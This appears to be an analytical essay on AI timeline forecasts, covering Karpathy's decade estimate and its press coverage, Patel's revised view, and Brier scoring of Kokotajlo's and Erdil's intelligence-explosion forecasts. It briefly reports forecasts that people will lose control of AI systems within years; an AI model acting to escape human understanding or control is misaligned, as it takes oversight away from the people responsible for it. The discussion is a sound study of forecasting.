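Karpathy's remark that the industry was passing off "slop" as amazing was also narrower than many readers realised. He had recently written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code with everything needed for a small version of ChatGPT. AI models were little help because they kept trying to use a standard component where he had deliberately written his own. He found them useful for routine code, and said in the same passage that "the models are amazing".

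He defined AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, though he granted that people now usually leave out physical work. Yet he expected the economy to keep growing at about 2% a year after AGI arrived. He saw computers, compilers and search engines as part of one long process of automation, and thought the world had been in an intelligence explosion for decades. He also thought the most likely outcome was that people would gradually lose understanding and control of what AI systems were doing.

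#### How the interview travelled

In the Fortune article *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, Roytburg (2025) reported that Karpathy thought AGI was "at least a decade away". He had said about a decade, so "at least" turned an estimate into a minimum. She also wrote that he called his timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions. In the post she drew on, he was comparing himself with people at San Francisco AI house parties and on his Twitter feed, and he added that he was still quite optimistic next to the growing number of AI sceptics. Roytburg did include his objection that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI."

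John Coogan of TBPN joked to his followers that it was time to sell AI stocks and buy food, water and guns, since even the steam engine was mediocre. His serious point was that the technology world had "whiplash" from hearing Karpathy so soon after Richard Sutton, who had called language models a dead end. Roytburg quoted the "whiplash" remark but left out the joke. Robert Miles found it odd that the anti-hype position was now that AGI is ten years away, which he considered alarming enough.

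Mowshowitz (2025), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought a decade seemed a very long time for useful agents, though less unreasonable for full AGI. He also calculated that if ten years is five to ten times the usual estimate, as Karpathy's post said, people at the parties Karpathy mentioned must expect AGI in one or two years. Mowshowitz's own circle expected it in four to ten.

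Mowshowitz objected mainly that Karpathy expected AI to progress over the next ten years at about the same pace as over the last ten, even though AI was already speeding up AI research. He also couldn't see how growth would stay at 2% if machines could do any mental task. Karpathy had guessed that work people could do entirely from home makes up 10% to 20% of the economy. Mowshowitz, with help from one of Anthropic's models, put knowledge work at around 75% of economic value.

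Both figures are rough, but Karpathy's also poses a problem for his own claim that AGI would not change the growth rate. If machines took over 15% of the economy's work at almost no cost during a decade, and the people they replaced found other work that was just as productive, output would end up nearly 18% higher than otherwise. That would add about 1.6 percentage points to growth each year. Karpathy could answer that businesses would take much longer than a decade to adopt the machines. He did stress slow adoption, but saying that growth would rise slowly is different from saying that it would not rise at all.

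#### The record he was relying on

Karpathy trusted his intuition because he had heard "very reputable people" get their forecasts wrong throughout his career. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted that AI would eliminate the job of radiologist. Computer vision became very good, but the number of radiologists grew. Karpathy said this was because the job is messy and involves patients as well as images.

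People remember a famous failed forecast more easily than progress that nobody forecast, which biases this informal scorecard. Mowshowitz looked at the same 15 years and concluded that AI had advanced far more than people generally expected, especially since 2018. The Forecasting Research Institute, which writes its questions in advance and can score every answer, also found that AI's test scores had outpaced most of its forecasters' predictions. Optimists may be too early in predicting that AI will do whole jobs, while everyone else may underestimate how soon models gain new abilities.

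Roytburg listed the forecasts that Karpathy's contradicted, and a year later they are useful to check. Elon Musk predicted AGI in 2025 or 2026, so less than a month remains for that forecast to come true. Amodei expected AI that is "better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, which leaves a year. Sam Altman's date for AI that beats any person in any specialty is 2030. Jensen Huang called 2025 the year of AI agents, but Willison's disagreement with Karpathy shows that this is too vague to score.

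#### What happened to the agents

Three days after the interview, Anthropic released a web version of Claude Code. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* compares Karpathy's "slop" remark with what followed, including developers trying these tools more seriously over the winter holidays. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives figures from later in the year. Among OpenAI's researchers, the top 10% of AI users ran about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

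The companies chose these measures, and high spending on agents shows that people use them but not how much the agents get done. Even so, Karpathy's description of coding agents was out of date within months. His wider claim has held up better. Agents still don't learn on the job as an intern does, by remembering what the boss said last week, and in November 2026 Patel was still complaining that GPT-6 couldn't do his video editing. Karpathy's forecast of a decade has nine years to run and is still undecided, though it will have been far too long if an AI that learns on the job appears in 2028.

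Karpathy joined Anthropic on 19 May 2026. Axios's *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he went to the pre-training team. The previous October, while running an education company, he had told Patel that he wasn't sure he could improve on what the laboratories were doing. According to Fortune (2026), he said that the next few years would be "especially formative".

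The move fits his old view about the date as well as it fits a change of mind. He had complained to Patel that the text used in pre-training is mostly "total garbage", and that models memorise too much of it. He wanted to strip out the facts and keep the part that reasons, which he called the cognitive core, and a pre-training team is the obvious place to try that. The phrase "especially formative" is also consistent with expecting AGI in either 2028 or 2035.

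### Patel changes his mind

Patel had reached a view similar to Karpathy's in a different way. In June 2025 he wrote that AGI was not right around the corner. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and the experience had led him to expect AGI later than he had before. He already believed that companies were slow to adopt the models because the models lacked basic abilities, a view he later shared with Amodei.

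Patel held roughly this position into 2026. By his account, he would have said early in the year that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In an essay published on 13 November, he expected it by 2030 and thought it might come as early as 2027, having changed his mind within about three months.

Mathematics did most to persuade him. In 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 the best ones could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition, in 2025 one reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. (He recalls asking Amodei "only two years ago" why models made no discoveries. The recording he links to is the August 2023 interview, so the change took more than three years.)

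Patel then argued that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is best at. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that models prove things but show little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel accepted this but replied that it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a new concept more than a long list of solved problems because they want understanding. A laboratory mainly wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, and doesn't much care whether anyone understands why it works. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas believes that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since the ideas were already available and only had to be combined.

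He also had evidence that the speed-up had begun. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

Much of this is persuasive, especially the point about what laboratories want. But METR's finding and the success in mathematics are both limited to well-defined tasks. The argument is weaker where a researcher has to decide which experiment is worth a large amount of computing power. Patel also hasn't seen a solution to the problem that made him cautious in 2025. He now seems to expect automated researchers to solve it, so his new forecast depends heavily on recursive self-improvement.

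His new forecast is easier to check than most. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, a less demanding standard than AI that far surpasses them. But he gave no probability, so if 2030 passes without it, nobody will know whether he had thought it 55% or 95% likely.

### Scoring Kokotajlo and Erdil

Two weeks after the essay, Patel released a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. In Patel's summary, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

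The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which meteorologists first used for weather forecasts:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 100% scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Because Kokotajlo gave only a minimum, the table shows his score for 50% and, as an example, for 60%.

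| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, at 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Kokotajlo, at 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kokotajlo, at 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If 2029 arrives without an explosion, Erdil will have a much better score than Kokotajlo, but that won't show that he was right, because an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. A reader who now considers Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% equally likely to be the true probability should become about 62% confident in Erdil's number if no explosion happens, and about 71% confident in Kokotajlo's if one does.

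More questions would make it easier to tell which forecaster is better. Suppose that every event has a 50% chance, and that one forecaster always says 50% while another always says 20%. The second forecaster gets the better score half the time on a single question, but only about 17% of the time over ten unrelated questions.

Forecasts about AI are usually related. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, Kokotajlo, Patel and Christiano will all look like good forecasters for the same reason, so if ten of their forecasts came true together, that would be closer to one success than to ten.

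The debate also shows that a scorer has to decide exactly what was forecast before calculating a score. In the transcript, Erdil gives 10% to 20% for "the next three years", which run to November 2029, while the summary stops at the end of 2028. At 10% he would score 0.81 if the explosion came. He was also describing a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving themselves without more chips or more real-world data. If superintelligence arrived because companies built far more data centres, Erdil could fairly say that the event he forecast hadn't happened.

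Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control of AI in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. If they do slow down, the forecast couldn't fairly be counted as right or wrong, though his supporters and critics would probably argue about whether the slowdown was substantial.

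Kokotajlo has also revised his dates several times. When "AI 2027" came out, his median for superintelligence was 2027, and he soon told Ross Douthat that it had moved to 2028. Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that it later moved to 2029, partly because a METR study suggested that AI assistants were slowing experienced programmers down. In the debate with Erdil, he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Each change may have been a sensible response to the evidence, but a supporter could now cite one of his forecasts as correct for almost any date from 2027 to 2029, so anyone scoring them should choose in advance which one counts.

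Erdil ended with two forecasts that people can check much sooner. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Taken literally, the first forecast would fail if no AI could beat one obscure game, so he and Kokotajlo would do well to agree on a list of games now.
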